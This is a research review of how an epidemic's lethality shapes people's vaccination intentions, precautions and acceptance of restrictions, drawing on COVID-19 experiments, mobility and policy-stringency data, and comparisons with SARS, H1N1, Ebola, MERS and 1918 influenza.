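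About 80% of respondents said they would be vaccinated. Intentions were 5 percentage points lower when the chance of infection was low and 6 points lower when the White House and the experts disagreed. Whether the death rate was 1.5% or 10% had no statistically significant effect. Some respondents read about infection and death rates that together gave an average American a 0.4% chance of dying from the virus within a year, and others read about rates that gave an 8.5% chance, but their willingness to be vaccinated differed little.

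There are several possible reasons. Many of the people who refused distrusted vaccines, and a deadlier disease doesn't make a vaccine seem safer. Some may also have ignored the death rate they read. Respondents discounted the stated chance of infection, since the two versions were 60 percentage points apart but people's own estimates differed by only about 17. Thunström and colleagues didn't ask people to estimate the death rate for the average American, so it is unclear how much the stated rate changed their beliefs. Finally, both death rates, 1.5% and 10%, may have been above the threshold at which respondents consider a disease very deadly. Both would have fallen in the top categories of the 2007 US pandemic plan.

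A survey about a hypothetical disease had a similar result. In *Risk of disease and willingness to vaccinate in the United States*, Baumgaertner, Ridenhour and colleagues (2020) found that more Americans were willing to vaccinate when there were more local cases, but how severe or deadly the disease was made no significant difference. They acknowledge that this could be due to the survey's design, or that people may use a rule of thumb in which they register that a disease is dangerous but ignore how dangerous it is.

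By contrast, uninsured patients at free clinics more often said they would take a vaccine against the deadlier of two diseases. In *Vaccine Beliefs Among Uninsured People Receiving Care at Free Clinics*, 86% of participants said they would take a vaccine against a rare disease that kills half of those who catch it, and 73% would take one against a common disease that kills 1%. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the diseases differed in how common they were as well as in lethality. But the same people answered both questions, which made the contrast between 50% and 1% hard to miss.

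People in Singapore and Guinea could also compare one outbreak with another, unlike the Americans in Thunström's experiment. Someone who reads that a disease kills 1.5% of those infected may not know whether that is a lot until they see 10% beside it. Since people live through one epidemic at a time, experiments that show each person a single rate are probably the better guide to how they would react. But people can still compare a new disease with others they remember, such as seasonal influenza, and this could make a very lethal epidemic stand out.

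### When people learn the actual death rate

Most Americans greatly overestimated how likely COVID-19 was to kill younger people, so researchers could change beliefs about its lethality by telling people the truth. *Socially Optimal Mistakes?* (Abel, Byker and Carpenter, 2020) asked 928 people in March 2020 how many out of 1,000 infected people their own age would die. The participants' average age was 37, and their average answer was equivalent to 3.4%. The best estimate at the time for people under 40 was 0.2%.

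The researchers then told one randomly chosen group the estimated death rate for their age. Two other groups also learned the rate for older people, which was 14.8% for those over 80, and a control group learned neither. To avoid relying on what people said about themselves, the researchers secretly recorded whether participants finished two short videos from the CDC, and invited them to donate up to 50 cents of their pay to its emergency fund.

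Learning that the virus was less deadly than they had thought did not make people less interested in protecting themselves. About 45% of each group finished the video on self-protection. But people who learned only the death rate for their own age were 9 percentage points less likely than the control group to finish the video on protecting older people, a relative drop of 28%. There was no such drop among people who also learned the death rate for older people. People who learned both rates were about 7 percentage points more likely to donate than the control group, although the evidence for this is weak.

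A follow-up with 193 people in May suggests why the effects were so small. People who had seen the figure of 0.2% for those under 40 still put the death rate at just under 2%, while those who had not yet seen it put it at 4%. When Abel and colleagues asked people how the information compared with their expectations, 43% said it was about the same, including many who had guessed about ten times too high. These people seem to have regarded both 0.2% and 2% as low. This resembles Weber's finding about small changes in a stimulus, although the difference here was tenfold.

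People who said the risk was higher than they had expected were the most likely to donate and to watch the video about older people. Yet among those who had learned only the rate for their own age, 72% of the people who said this had first overestimated that rate. Dread also predicted behaviour better than the size of a person's original error did. These are correlations within small groups, but they fit the idea that people react to a broad impression that a disease is or isn't very deadly, and only loosely to the actual death rate.

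Deaths among friends and relatives may shape people's impression of how deadly a disease is more than statistics do. People who knew someone who had died of COVID-19 estimated its death rate to be about twice as high as other people did. If personal losses do have this effect, a disease with an IFR of 5% could cause much more alarm than one with an IFR of 0.5%, even among people who never read a fatality rate, because more of them would know someone who had died. This assumes that similar numbers of people catch each disease.

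### Fatalism

A more dangerous disease could also discourage people from protecting themselves. *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* defines fatalism as the belief that one's actions have little or no effect on important outcomes. Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested for it in an experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They showed one group high expert estimates of how infectious the virus was and another group low estimates, and compared both with a control group. People were less willing to take precautions the more infectious they believed the virus to be.

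A simple model shows how this could be reasonable. Suppose someone will meet n infected people, and each meeting passes on the virus with probability p. The chance of escaping infection is (1 − p)ⁿ, so skipping one meeting lowers the chance of infection by

p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

This rises with p at first, but it falls once p is above 1/n, because the other meetings will probably infect the person anyway. With 20 meetings:

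| Chance of infection at each meeting | Chance of infection overall | Reduction from skipping one meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0.8 points |
| 5% | 64% | 1.9 points |
| 20% | 99% | 0.3 points |

Someone who believes the last row has little reason to skip one dinner. The model may also explain why a higher chance of infection made Americans more willing to be vaccinated in Thunström's experiment. A vaccine protects people at every meeting, so one that prevents 60% of infections is more useful when infection is more likely.

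Lethality has a different effect in this model. If L is the harm from being infected, including the risk of death, then skipping a meeting is worth L × p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Doubling L doubles the value of the precaution, whatever p is. If L rose tenfold, skipping one meeting in the last row would be worth more than skipping one in the middle row was before the rise. Someone who reasons this way would never respond to a deadlier but equally contagious disease by taking fewer precautions.

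People may not reason this way. They might assume that a very deadly disease is also impossible to avoid, or feel so helpless that they stop weighing pros and cons. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* describes research by Jimenez and colleagues in which people with fatalistic beliefs about COVID-19, including associating it with death, did less to protect themselves. *COVID-19: the relationship between perceptions of risk and behaviours during lockdown* reports some support, among people in Britain during the first lockdown, for the hypothesis that people invest less in their health when they expect to die from causes they can't control.

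Both findings are correlations, and people who are already depressed or in poor health might be more fatalistic and also take fewer precautions. Neither study assigned people to believe in a higher or lower death rate, and the experiments that did found no clear sign that a deadlier disease makes people give up. A high death rate could make people fatalistic, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for fatalism about infection.

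### Fear and civil liberties

People who are more afraid for their health are more willing to give up rights. For *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) collected about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries from March 2020 to January 2021. At the start of the pandemic, 77% of respondents said they were willing to sacrifice some civil liberties, ranging from 42% in Japan to 83% in China. In every country, people with less income or education were less willing.

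To test whether fear was the cause, the researchers gave a random half of the respondents in one of the surveys information about what would happen if COVID-19 spread unchecked. The material included an explanation of exponential growth, photographs of overwhelmed hospitals, and a description of how distancing could slow the virus. The researchers also used weekly COVID-19 deaths in each respondent's region as a natural source of variation in fear, and adjusted for money worries, confidence in the government and the strictness of local rules.

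The two methods produced fairly similar estimates. A rise of one standard deviation in health fears increased willingness to give up one's own rights by 17 percentage points in the experiment and by 10.7 points in the analysis of regional deaths. In the regional analysis, willingness to sacrifice a free press rose by almost 20 points and willingness to weaken privacy protections by almost 14. Alsan and colleagues calculate that an increase in fear this large would close most of the gap between the average American and the average Chinese respondent.

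The experiment also lowered the number of lives people thought a policy had to save before they would support it. With the same increase in fear, this minimum fell by about 12 lives, from 49, for tracking sick people and by 15, from 55, for tracking everyone.

A deadlier virus would probably have made people accept harsher rules, but these figures do not show how much harsher. They measure the effects of a given increase in fear, without showing how much fear a higher IFR would cause, and in some of the other experiments a higher IFR did not increase fear. The information about hospitals also covered the speed of the epidemic and the benefits of distancing, so it did not isolate lethality. The regional data are closer to the assumption in the SEIRb model, since they concern people's reactions to recent deaths from a single virus.

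Support for restrictions can depend more on their effect on unemployment than on whether people hear about infections or deaths. In the experiments in *Trading-off health safety, civil liberties, and unemployment based on communication strategies*, participants voted on whether to lift COVID-19 measures. About 13% voted to lift them when told this would lead to more infections, and about 15% when told it would lead to deaths in high-risk groups, so hearing about deaths produced no more support for the measures than hearing about infections. The share rose to 25% when participants had to weigh higher unemployment against infections.

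### Numbers of victims

Psychologists have found three easily confused patterns in how people react to the number of victims. In psychophysical numbing, concern levels off as deaths rise. In compassion fade, sympathy or help falls as the number of victims rises, so a group can receive less than one person does. The identifiable victim effect is a stronger reaction to a particular person, with a name or a face, than to anonymous victims or statistics.

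Numbing means that each additional death adds less concern than the one before, though total concern can still rise with the death toll. If concern grows with the square root of the death toll, it is about 3.2 times as great at 10,000 deaths as at 1,000, but one more death adds only about a third as much concern.

The Guinean ratings show something like numbing. Among people who cared about support services as well as the disease, raising the number of cases in a community of 2,000 from 5 to 100 increased the average rating only from 4.6 to 5.0. Raising the fatality rate from 10% to 90% had more than four times as large an effect, even though it multiplied expected deaths by nine, while the increase in cases multiplied them by twenty. But in Alsan's regional data, more deaths made people more afraid and more willing to accept restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse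 of concern as deaths rise.

Because of the identifiable victim effect, one well-known death might affect the response to an outbreak as much as thousands of unknown ones. *Stimulating Influenza Vaccination via Prosocial Motives* offers some support for a weaker claim. Some participants read about a person who had suffered from influenza because others had not been vaccinated. Among people who had skipped the vaccine the previous year, reading any of three such messages raised the share who intended to get it from 24% to 31%. Making the victim identifiable increased sympathy, but its separate effect on this group's intentions was only marginally significant.

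Younger victims drew more sympathy too, but people who read about them were no more motivated to help others. An epidemic that kills children therefore might not produce much more compliance than one that kills old people. Parents might still react strongly because their own children were in danger, but a message about a stranger doesn't test that.

*Persuasive Messages for Improving Adherence to COVID-19 Prevention Behaviors* describes an experiment by researchers in Canada that compared a plain list of COVID-19 precautions with five kinds of persuasive message, one of which featured an identifiable victim. Before reading any message, participants rated their intention to follow the precautions at 87 out of 100 on average. That left little room for even a very moving story to raise intentions, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that would matter among less cautious people.

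### Intentions and behaviour

Nearly all of these studies measure what people say they would do. People may exaggerate their willingness to follow rules because it sounds responsible, and because they can support a lockdown in a survey without having to live under it. If everyone exaggerated equally, the measured levels of support would be too high, but comparisons between a mild and a deadly disease would still be informative. But if people who would really ignore a mild disease claim that they would take precautions, the studies will underestimate how much a disease's deadliness changes behavior.

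What people say sometimes differs from what they do. In Abel's experiment, information about the risk to older people made participants less likely to say they would cancel a dinner party but somewhat more likely to donate money. Abel and colleagues cite a Danish experiment in which text messages about COVID-19 changed people's intentions but not their behaviour. In Alsan's survey, by contrast, people's answers about civil liberties were correlated with whether they signed petitions against lockdowns and vaccine mandates or donated to groups that defend privacy and the press. In Alsan's experiment, greater fear raised willingness to download a contact-tracing app by 24 percentage points.

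Most of the participants answered during the first frightening weeks of COVID-19. People asked about a hypothetical death rate in a calm year might start out less afraid, and a higher rate might have a larger or smaller effect on their answers. A survey also takes only a few minutes, while an epidemic can bring months of lost income and loneliness. Alsan and colleagues provide some of the only evidence here on duration. Over eleven months, fear rose and fell with the virus, but a given amount of fear continued to have about the same effect on people's willingness to give up rights.

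The experiments also leave out the feedback that drives the models. A participant who reads about a 10% fatality rate doesn't see shops close, neighbours put on masks or infections fall because everyone else is staying home. Answers from the public don't show when ministers would act, although strong public support for a lockdown would presumably make ordering one easier.

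## What governments and people did as COVID-19 deaths rose and fell

The experiments measured what people said they would do. During COVID-19, researchers could also record what governments ordered and where people went as deaths rose and fell, which happened several times in most countries. Rules and behaviour changed with deaths to some extent, especially in the first months. But much of the response began before many people had died, and compliance did not always depend on fear.

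### Deaths and government rules

*Drivers of COVID-19 policy stringency in 175 countries and territories* (Jalloh, Zeebari and colleagues, 2022) compared each country's weekly cases and deaths with its score on the stringency index. The index combines nine indicators, including school closures, limits on gatherings, stay-at-home orders and travel bans. From March to August 2020, one more weekly death per 100,000 people (about 3,300 more deaths a week in a country with the population of the United States) was associated with a score 2.1 points higher within a week.

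| Period | Points per extra death per 100,000 (95% confidence interval) | Points per extra case per 100,000 | Median stringency |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to August 2020 | 2.1 (1.3 to 2.9) | 0.11 | 68.5 |
| September 2020 to February 2021 | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.6) | 0.02 | 56.5 |
| March to August 2021 | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.0) | 0.02 | 54.6 |

Jalloh and colleagues conclude that rules were more strongly linked to deaths than to cases. This is true when one death is compared with one case, but if 2% of diagnosed people die, there are 50 cases for every death. In the first period, 50 cases were linked to 5.5 points and one death to only 2.1. Hale and colleagues, cited in *The value conflict between freedom and security*, found that early policies broadly tracked reported cases. Whether governments respond to cases or deaths matters because, as in the models, only a government that watches deaths would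 react sooner to a deadlier virus.

Two points out of 100 is also a small change. At that rate, a government would need about 33 weekly deaths per 100,000 people to go from no rules to the median score of 68.5. That is more than half the rate in New York City during the worst week of its first wave. Most governments must have tightened their rules long before that, when few of their own people had died. In the regional estimates, one more death per 100,000 went with about 2 points in Europe and none in the Americas, but with 25 points in Africa and 97 in the Western Pacific. A 97-point change covers nearly the entire scale, so the last figure makes no sense for a whole death per 100,000 and suggests that governments there reacted strongly to much lower death rates. These results would fit a response that rises steeply at first and then flattens, but the regional estimates are very uncertain,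 and in the Eastern Mediterranean more deaths went with looser rules.

### Why the link weakened

The link between deaths and rules weakened by about two thirds from the first period to the last. The confidence intervals for those two periods don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Governments and the public may have grown tired of restrictions, or used to death tolls that would have shocked them a year earlier. Vaccines also gave governments another way to prevent deaths. But few people had received one before February 2021, so vaccination can't explain much of the first drop, from 2.1 to 1.3.

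The link between deaths and the response could also have weakened without any change in attitudes. Recorded deaths worldwide were higher in both later periods than in the first. If the response levels off as deaths rise, the average effect of a death will shrink.

Some governments may have become slower to act rather than less willing. When Jalloh and colleagues looked four weeks after the deaths instead of one, the three figures were 0.9, 1.2 and 0.3, so the link was no weaker in the second period than in the first. Governments also became more selective. Averaged across countries, they closed all schools on 61% of days in the first period and 21% in the last, while limits on gatherings of more than ten people rose from 40% of days to 47%. General exhaustion would probably have weakened both rules, so it seems more likely that governments dropped a very disruptive measure and kept a less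 disruptive one.

### Whether deaths caused the rules

Jalloh and colleagues say they cannot infer causes from these associations. They adjusted for national income and health spending and allowed each country its own trend over time, but they had no comparable data on how full hospitals were. A government that closed schools because intensive care beds were running out would therefore appear to be reacting to deaths. Strict rules also prevent later deaths, which could hide part of the effect of deaths on rules.

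Governments also watched one another. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) studied the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in the spring of 2020. They found that other countries' earlier actions strongly influenced which measures a government adopted, and that the timing seems to have depended more on neighbours' decisions than on each country's own assessment of its epidemic.

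*Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) followed OECD countries until March 2022 and found that governments tended to tighten their rules after their neighbours did, but did not relax them when their neighbours relaxed theirs. This pattern was stronger in countries with weaker institutions.

Deaths can still matter when governments copy each other. If deaths in Italy led it to close its schools, and other countries then followed its example, those deaths had a large effect that can't be seen by comparing each country's rules with its own deaths. A deadlier virus might therefore lead many countries to adopt strict rules as soon as it had killed many people in one of them. Those rules might also outlast the danger, because governments copied each other when they tightened rules but not when they loosened them.

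### Staying home before the orders

Americans started staying home before their governments told them to. In *Private Precaution and Public Restrictions*, Cronin and Evans (2020) found from phone records that people changed their behaviour between 8 and 14 March 2020, well before the stay-at-home orders. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that people in the 25 hardest-hit counties cut their daily trips 6 to 29 days before their states ordered them to stay home, CIDRAP News reported.

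*Mandated and Voluntary Social Distancing during the COVID-19 Epidemic* (Gupta, Simon and Wing, 2020) found large drops in movement even in states that never issued a stay-at-home order. Most of the early studies it reviewed estimated that an order reduced movement by about 5 to 10% in its first week. People also began going out again before the orders ended, and the official reopenings explained almost none of the increase in movement.

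*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) tried to separate the effect of fear from that of law by comparing neighbouring counties that had different rules at the same time. Business activity fell by 60 percentage points, of which the study attributes only 7 to legal restrictions, according to *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Visits to shops fell furthest in counties where more people had died of COVID-19. Customers also switched from large, busy shops to smaller, quieter ones in the same trade, which they had reason to do if they feared infection but not if they were only obeying the law.

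These comparisons may understate the effect of orders. An order in one county could alarm people in the next, and the comparison would then count their reaction as voluntary. Some people may also have stayed home without an order because their employer or their children's school had closed. Orders did move customers from restaurants and bars to grocers. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Syverson said the findings do not mean that lockdowns are ineffective. People who are protecting themselves may still take risks that endanger others.

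Phone data have limits too. They show whether someone went to a shop, but not whether she wore a mask or kept her distance there.

Shoppers stayed away most where more people had died, so a virus that killed more people would probably have kept more of them at home. But deaths nearby can't explain the sudden drop in shopping in mid-March, when most counties had recorded none. News from elsewhere must have contributed, and the federal government's declaration of a national emergency on 13 March may have too. People react more to some distant deaths than to others. Atkeson and Kissler (2024) point out in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19* that New Yorkers reacted late despite clear warnings from Italy a few weeks earlier. Deaths in New York then seemed to affect the rest of the country much more than deaths in Europe had.

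### Fear and compliance in Norway

If fear makes people comply, someone who becomes more worried should follow the rules more closely. Bjørkheim, Hystad and Sætrevik tested this in *Relationship between perceived risk and compliance with infection control measures* (2026) by surveying the same 2,190 Norwegians in March, June, late summer and November 2020. Participants rated four risks from 1 to 5: that they would catch the virus, that an average adult would catch it, that they would become seriously ill, and that their everyday life would change a lot. They also rated how strongly they agreed that they were doing their best to follow official advice.

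The researchers separated each person's usual level of worry and compliance from the ups and downs around it. They could then check whether, for example, someone who was more worried than usual in June complied more than usual in late summer. They found almost no relationship, with three estimates of −0.03, 0.00 and −0.04 on a standardised scale. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.10. The result held when they combined the questions about risk in 15 different ways. People who were generally more worried did not report significantly more compliance either.

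Average compliance also did not closely follow average perceived risk. Perceived risk fell from 3.0 in March to 2.1 in June, while compliance fell only from 4.7 to 4.4. By November, when the virus was spreading faster than at any earlier point in the study, perceived risk had risen to 2.7, but compliance had fallen slightly to 4.3.

In November, people who felt more at risk of infection than usual complied slightly less. Perceived risk of serious illness showed no such pattern. Bjørkheim and colleagues suggest that some people may have come to see infection as inevitable. That would fit the earlier experiments, in which fatalism was a response to how contagious the virus was, not how deadly.

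Surveys in the United Kingdom did find a link. Bjørkheim and colleagues describe research by Schneider and colleagues in which people who saw more risk took more precautions in all five surveys over ten months. The surveys questioned different people each time, so they could not show whether individuals changed their behaviour when their worry changed. But this can't fully explain why the British and Norwegian results differ, because in Norway even the comparison between more and less worried people showed no clear link.

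### Duty, norms and rules

Duty might explain the Norwegian results better than fear does. An earlier analysis of the March survey linked compliance to trust in the authorities and a wish to protect others. In the United States, Reinders Folmer and colleagues found that people kept their distance more if they felt a duty to obey rules, saw others complying and were able to comply themselves. But compliance fell over three months, and part of the decline was associated with a falling sense of threat, so fear still seems to have mattered there.

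A survey in China suggests that rules can matter more than fear for some precautions. Rui, Yang and Chen (2021), in *Information Sources, Risk Perception, and Efficacy Appraisal's Prediction of Engagement*, questioned 1,942 people in six cities, in six rounds between February and April 2020. On average, people rated the disease about as serious in the last round (6.2 out of 7) as in the first (6.1). But their average score for staying home fell from 4.1 to 3.6 out of 5 as businesses reopened and the lockdown of Wuhan ended. Mask-wearing barely changed. Rui and colleagues suggest that people may have been partly complying with orders rather than choosing freely.

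Among people questioned in the same round, those who considered the disease more serious took precautions more often in 8 of the 18 comparisons, and this link appeared most often for hand-washing. Believing that one was likely to catch the virus never predicted more precautions, and in two rounds people who believed this stayed home less. This may be because people who went out more knew they were more exposed. Seriousness is closer to lethality than the chance of infection is, so these results give some support to the idea that a deadlier disease would make people more careful.

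The Norwegian study is weaker evidence about a much deadlier disease. Norway had relatively few deaths, and average perceived risk never rose above the middle of the scale. Stated compliance, which people may have exaggerated, was already so high that it could hardly have risen further. The study can't show how Norwegians would have reacted if one in twenty infected people had died, or whether they would have obeyed the much harsher rules their government might have imposed.

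People may also feel a stronger duty to stay home when a disease is more lethal, because anyone they infect is more likely to die. The Norwegian survey could not test this because its questions covered how likely other people were to be infected, but not how ill they would become.

### How long the response lasted

Americans kept up their precautions for much longer than experts had expected. Planners had drawn on the 1918 influenza pandemic, in which, Atkeson and Kissler note, cities sustained their measures for less than fifteen weeks and never cut transmission by as much as half. A prominent model of an influenza pandemic published by Ferguson and colleagues in 2006 implied that vaccines would do almost no good in the United States if vaccination started more than 120 days after the world's first case.

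COVID-19 vaccines prevented a great many deaths even though they took more than a year to arrive. Blood surveys suggest that only 11.5% of Americans had caught the virus by December 2020, and about two thirds were vaccinated before their first infection. Atkeson and Kissler estimate that this saved nearly 800,000 lives by February 2024. Caution kept most people from catching the virus before there was a vaccine, but without the vaccine most of them would have caught it later with no protection.

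Their estimate comes from a model in which behaviour reacts to deaths, much as in SEIRb. Daily deaths, D, multiply transmission by

exp(−κD)

where κ measures responsiveness. To match the size of the later waves, Atkeson and Kissler had to reduce κ in late 2020 to 35% of its original value. After that, it took nearly three times as many daily deaths to produce the same cut in transmission. This is close to the two-thirds decline that Jalloh and colleagues found in the link between deaths and rules, although one figure describes transmission in the United States and the other describes laws around the world.

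Atkeson and Kissler call the change fatigue, but they mention other researchers who think people may have relaxed because vaccines were on the way. Someone thinking ahead would have more reason to avoid infection if a vaccine were only months away, because they might then never face the virus unprotected. People might still have relaxed if they had simply concluded that the crisis was nearly over.

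Even after this decline, people kept responding to deaths. In the model, the infection fatality rate for people without immunity falls from 1% in 2020 to 0.5% in 2021 and 0.15% with the Omicron variant. During the Omicron wave of early 2022, infections rose far higher than ever before, but deaths rose much less. Atkeson and Kissler take this as evidence that people were reacting to deaths and not to infections, since they would have stopped the wave sooner if they had been reacting to infections.

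This suggests that people take fewer precautions against a milder virus. But Omicron was also better at infecting people with immunity, and it arrived when most Americans had some protection and had lived with the pandemic for two years. A deadlier variant at that point would have been a better test of whether people could become alarmed again.

Atkeson and Kissler doubt that anyone can predict the response to the next pandemic. They can't explain why people's reaction was so much shorter in 1918 than during COVID-19. People may have learned from COVID-19 to take new diseases seriously, or they may have come to distrust health warnings.

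### Would a deadlier virus have changed American politics?

Chris Hayes wrote that American politics would have been much the same with ten times as many deaths, and some evidence supports him. Douthat recalled that the legal scholar Richard Epstein had predicted about 5,000 American deaths, and that the epidemiologist John Ioannidis had thought 10,000 a reasonable guess. Many conservatives were eager to believe them. By September 2021 the toll was more than 50 times as high as either prediction, yet Republicans still opposed closures, masks and vaccine mandates. If so large an error did not change their minds, ten times as many deaths might not have either.

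Douthat thought a different death toll would have changed some people's views. About 1 American in 500 had died, so it was easy to get through the pandemic, as he had, without losing a friend or relative. At 1 in 50, it would have been much harder. He suspected that COVID-19 was almost perfectly suited to dividing people, because it was deadly enough that alarmed people felt vindicated and mild enough that many sceptics did too. With a tenth of the deaths, he expected more liberals to have questioned the restrictions. With ten times as many, he expected more support for restrictions in Republican states, but not more unity. He thought governors would have tried to close their states' borders, states would have fought over medical supplies, and arguments over schools and experimental drugs would have been even worse.

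Hayes and Douthat may be partly talking about different things. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a closure, and a deadlier virus raises these figures to 95% and 55%. The partisan gap is still 40 points, as Hayes would expect, but most Republicans now support the closure, as Douthat would expect. Hayes's evidence that the parties kept disagreeing therefore doesn't show that deaths had no effect on either party.

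People's behaviour is better evidence for Douthat. Atkeson and Kissler found that residents of all fifty states, whatever their politics, quickly cut transmission until the epidemic had almost stopped growing, and kept transmission near that level throughout 2020. California and Florida, often held up as opposites, had very similar death rates after adjusting for age. These findings, along with the link between county deaths and shopping, suggest that rising deaths changed behaviour even where many people opposed the rules.

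State averages don't settle the argument about politics, because they combine Democrats with Republicans. The average could be the same whether both groups became somewhat more cautious or one became very cautious while the other barely changed. A direct test would follow members of both parties in places with many and few deaths, and check whether the gap between the parties narrowed as local deaths rose. If the gap stayed the same while both groups became more cautious, Hayes would be right about polarisation but wrong to conclude that a deadlier virus would have left policy unchanged.

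The difference in risk between young and old may also have kept people divided. The 2026 article *Refining the role of behavioural and social sciences in pandemic response post-COVID-19* argues that, because of this difference, people could reasonably disagree about how worried to be. Even if a virus were ten times as deadly at every age, young people would be in much less danger than their grandparents and might still resent following the same rules.

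Travel restrictions during COVID-19 lend some support to Douthat's prediction about borders. According to Jalloh and colleagues' figures, governments restricted movement between regions or cities on 49% of days from March to August 2020, and closed their national borders to all foreign travellers on about half. A year later the shares were 32% and 15%. Governments were evidently willing to shut people out when they were frightened enough, and a deadlier virus would have given American governors more reason to try the same.

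## Outbreaks of different lethality compared

The COVID-19 data concern a single virus, but outbreaks of different diseases have varied widely in lethality. At least two in five people with reported Ebola cases in West Africa died, while the 2009 influenza virus killed roughly one in 5,000 of the people it infected.

| Outbreak | Lethality as believed at the time | Later estimate | Death toll | Main measures | Surveyed compliance | Laws or institutions that followed |
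|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918 | No reliable figure | About 2% of cases or more | Perhaps 50 million | Closures, bans on gatherings, some mask orders | No surveys | New health laws in some countries |
| SARS, 2003 | 4% of cases in April, 15% in May | 10% of cases | 774 | Isolation, quarantine, travel warnings | About 90% wore masks in Hong Kong at the peak | International Health Regulations revised in 2005 |
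| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | About 0.4% in the first weeks | About 0.02% of infections | 18,000 confirmed, about 280,000 estimated | Early quarantines, school closures, vaccination | 27% vaccinated in the United States, 8% in France | A 2011 agreement on sharing influenza viruses, prompted mainly by bird flu |
| Ebola, West Africa, 2014–16 | Up to 90%, from past outbreaks | At least 40% of reported cases | Over 11,000 | Isolation, contact tracing, supervised burials, local quarantines | 18% in Conakry rejected quarantine in nearly every hypothetical case | WHO emergencies programme, Africa CDC, a vaccine fund |
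| MERS, South Korea, 2015 | About 40%, from the Middle East | 20% of cases | 38 | Quarantine of nearly 17,000 people, school closures | Fewer than a fifth wore masks around Seoul | Korean laws on testing, tracing and disclosure |
| COVID-19 | 3.4% of reported cases | 0.5 to 1% of infections in 2020 | 7 million reported, about 15 million estimated by the end of 2021 | Lockdowns, closures, masks, vaccination | Almost 100% wore masks in Hong Kong | Regulations amended, Pandemic Agreement not yet in force |

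*SARS-related Perceptions in Hong Kong* (Lau, Yang and colleagues, 2005) gives an early count of 916 SARS deaths, but WHO's final figure was 774 deaths among 8,096 cases. The estimate of 280,000 H1N1 deaths was published in 2012, so people in 2009 knew only the much smaller number of laboratory-confirmed deaths. The 40% figure for Ebola is too low because it counts patients with no recorded outcome as survivors.

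The three most lethal diseases, Ebola, MERS and SARS, killed the fewest people, which helps to separate the effect of lethality on the response from the effect of the death toll. If governments and the public had responded mainly to total deaths, H1N1 should have drawn a much stronger response than SARS.

### SARS and the International Health Regulations

SARS spread from southern China to Hong Kong in February 2003, and travellers carried it from there to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Its apparent lethality rose during the outbreak, partly because more of the early patients died as time passed.

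Governments isolated patients and quarantined their contacts. Taiwan quarantined more than 130,000 people, although it had fewer than 700 cases. Hong Kong never imposed a lockdown, but its residents took precautions. About 95% washed their hands more often and over 80% avoided crowded places, according to *Population Adherence to Infection Control Behaviors*. *Anticipated and current preventive behaviors* reports that about 90% wore masks in public at the peak. In one survey listed in the review *Efficacy and practice of facemask use in general population*, 61% of Hong Kong adults said they wore masks consistently.

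The response to SARS was so strong partly because the disease was lethal and partly because it could be contained. Patients were most infectious when they were already visibly ill, so health workers could stop the outbreak by finding and isolating them, which they had done by July 2003. Quarantining thousands of people is easier to justify if it can end an epidemic than if it can only slow one down.

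SARS also helped to change international law. Until then, the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the spread of disease between countries, had required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China had concealed the first SARS cases for months. In May 2005, WHO's members adopted new regulations covering any event that might become an international health emergency. Governments must report such an event within 24 hours of assessing it, and WHO can act on information from other sources if they don't. Every country must also build the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks.

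SARS killed fewer than a thousand people, but it contributed within two years to a major legal change, the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations. WHO's members had asked for a revision in 1995, so much of the work had begun before SARS appeared. By 2005 governments were also worried about H5N1 bird flu. The new rules were fairly easy to accept, since they mainly required countries to share information and didn't penalize those that failed to prepare.

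### Influenza in 1918 and 2009

People in some places took precautions early in the 2009 pandemic, although it is often remembered for public indifference. When Hong Kong found its first case on 1 May, officials quarantined 350 guests and staff in a hotel for a week. *Avoidance behaviors and negative psychological responses in the general population* (Lau, Griffiths and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 999 adults over the next five weeks, before the virus was spreading locally or had killed anyone in the city. About 77% were avoiding crowded places, hospitals or going out, but only 16% were very worried that they or their families would catch the virus, and only 21% thought it was highly fatal.

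People in Hong Kong became less cautious as H1N1 cases rose. In early May, when the city had one case, 48% of people avoided going out. By early June it had 30 cases, but only 36% did. The most likely explanation is that people had learned that H1N1 was mild.

Individuals who thought the virus was highly fatal were also more likely to avoid crowded places (64%, compared with 52% of everyone else). This difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for worry, age and other factors. But people who think a disease is deadly may avoid crowds because that belief worries them, in which case adjusting for worry would hide part of the belief's effect.

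Reactions were weaker in some other countries. Lau and Griffiths's team cite research in which only about 30% of people in the United Kingdom washed their hands more often than usual, while most people in Hong Kong did. Goodwin, Haque and colleagues surveyed 328 people in Malaysia and Europe just after WHO raised its pandemic alert to the second-highest level, and 26% were very concerned (*Initial psychological responses to Influenza A, H1N1 ("Swine flu")*, 2009).

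When a vaccine became available, only about 27% of Americans and 8% of people in France took it. People probably declined it partly because the disease was mild, but in many places the vaccine also arrived after infections had peaked, and some people worried that manufacturers had rushed it.

Smallpox, a deadlier disease, had drawn a very different response in Yugoslavia in 1972. It infected 175 people and killed 35, and the authorities set out to vaccinate the whole population of about 18 million, as Cvetković, Nikolić and colleagues (2020) recount in *Preparedness and Preventive Behaviors for a Pandemic Disaster Caused by COVID-19*. They brought the epidemic under control within four weeks of detecting the first case. However, Yugoslavia had an authoritarian government and a familiar, effective vaccine, so lethality explains only part of the contrast with 2009. The emergency does not seem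 to have had much lasting effect, as Cvetković's team cite research suggesting that Serbia, then part of Yugoslavia, remained poorly prepared for epidemics.

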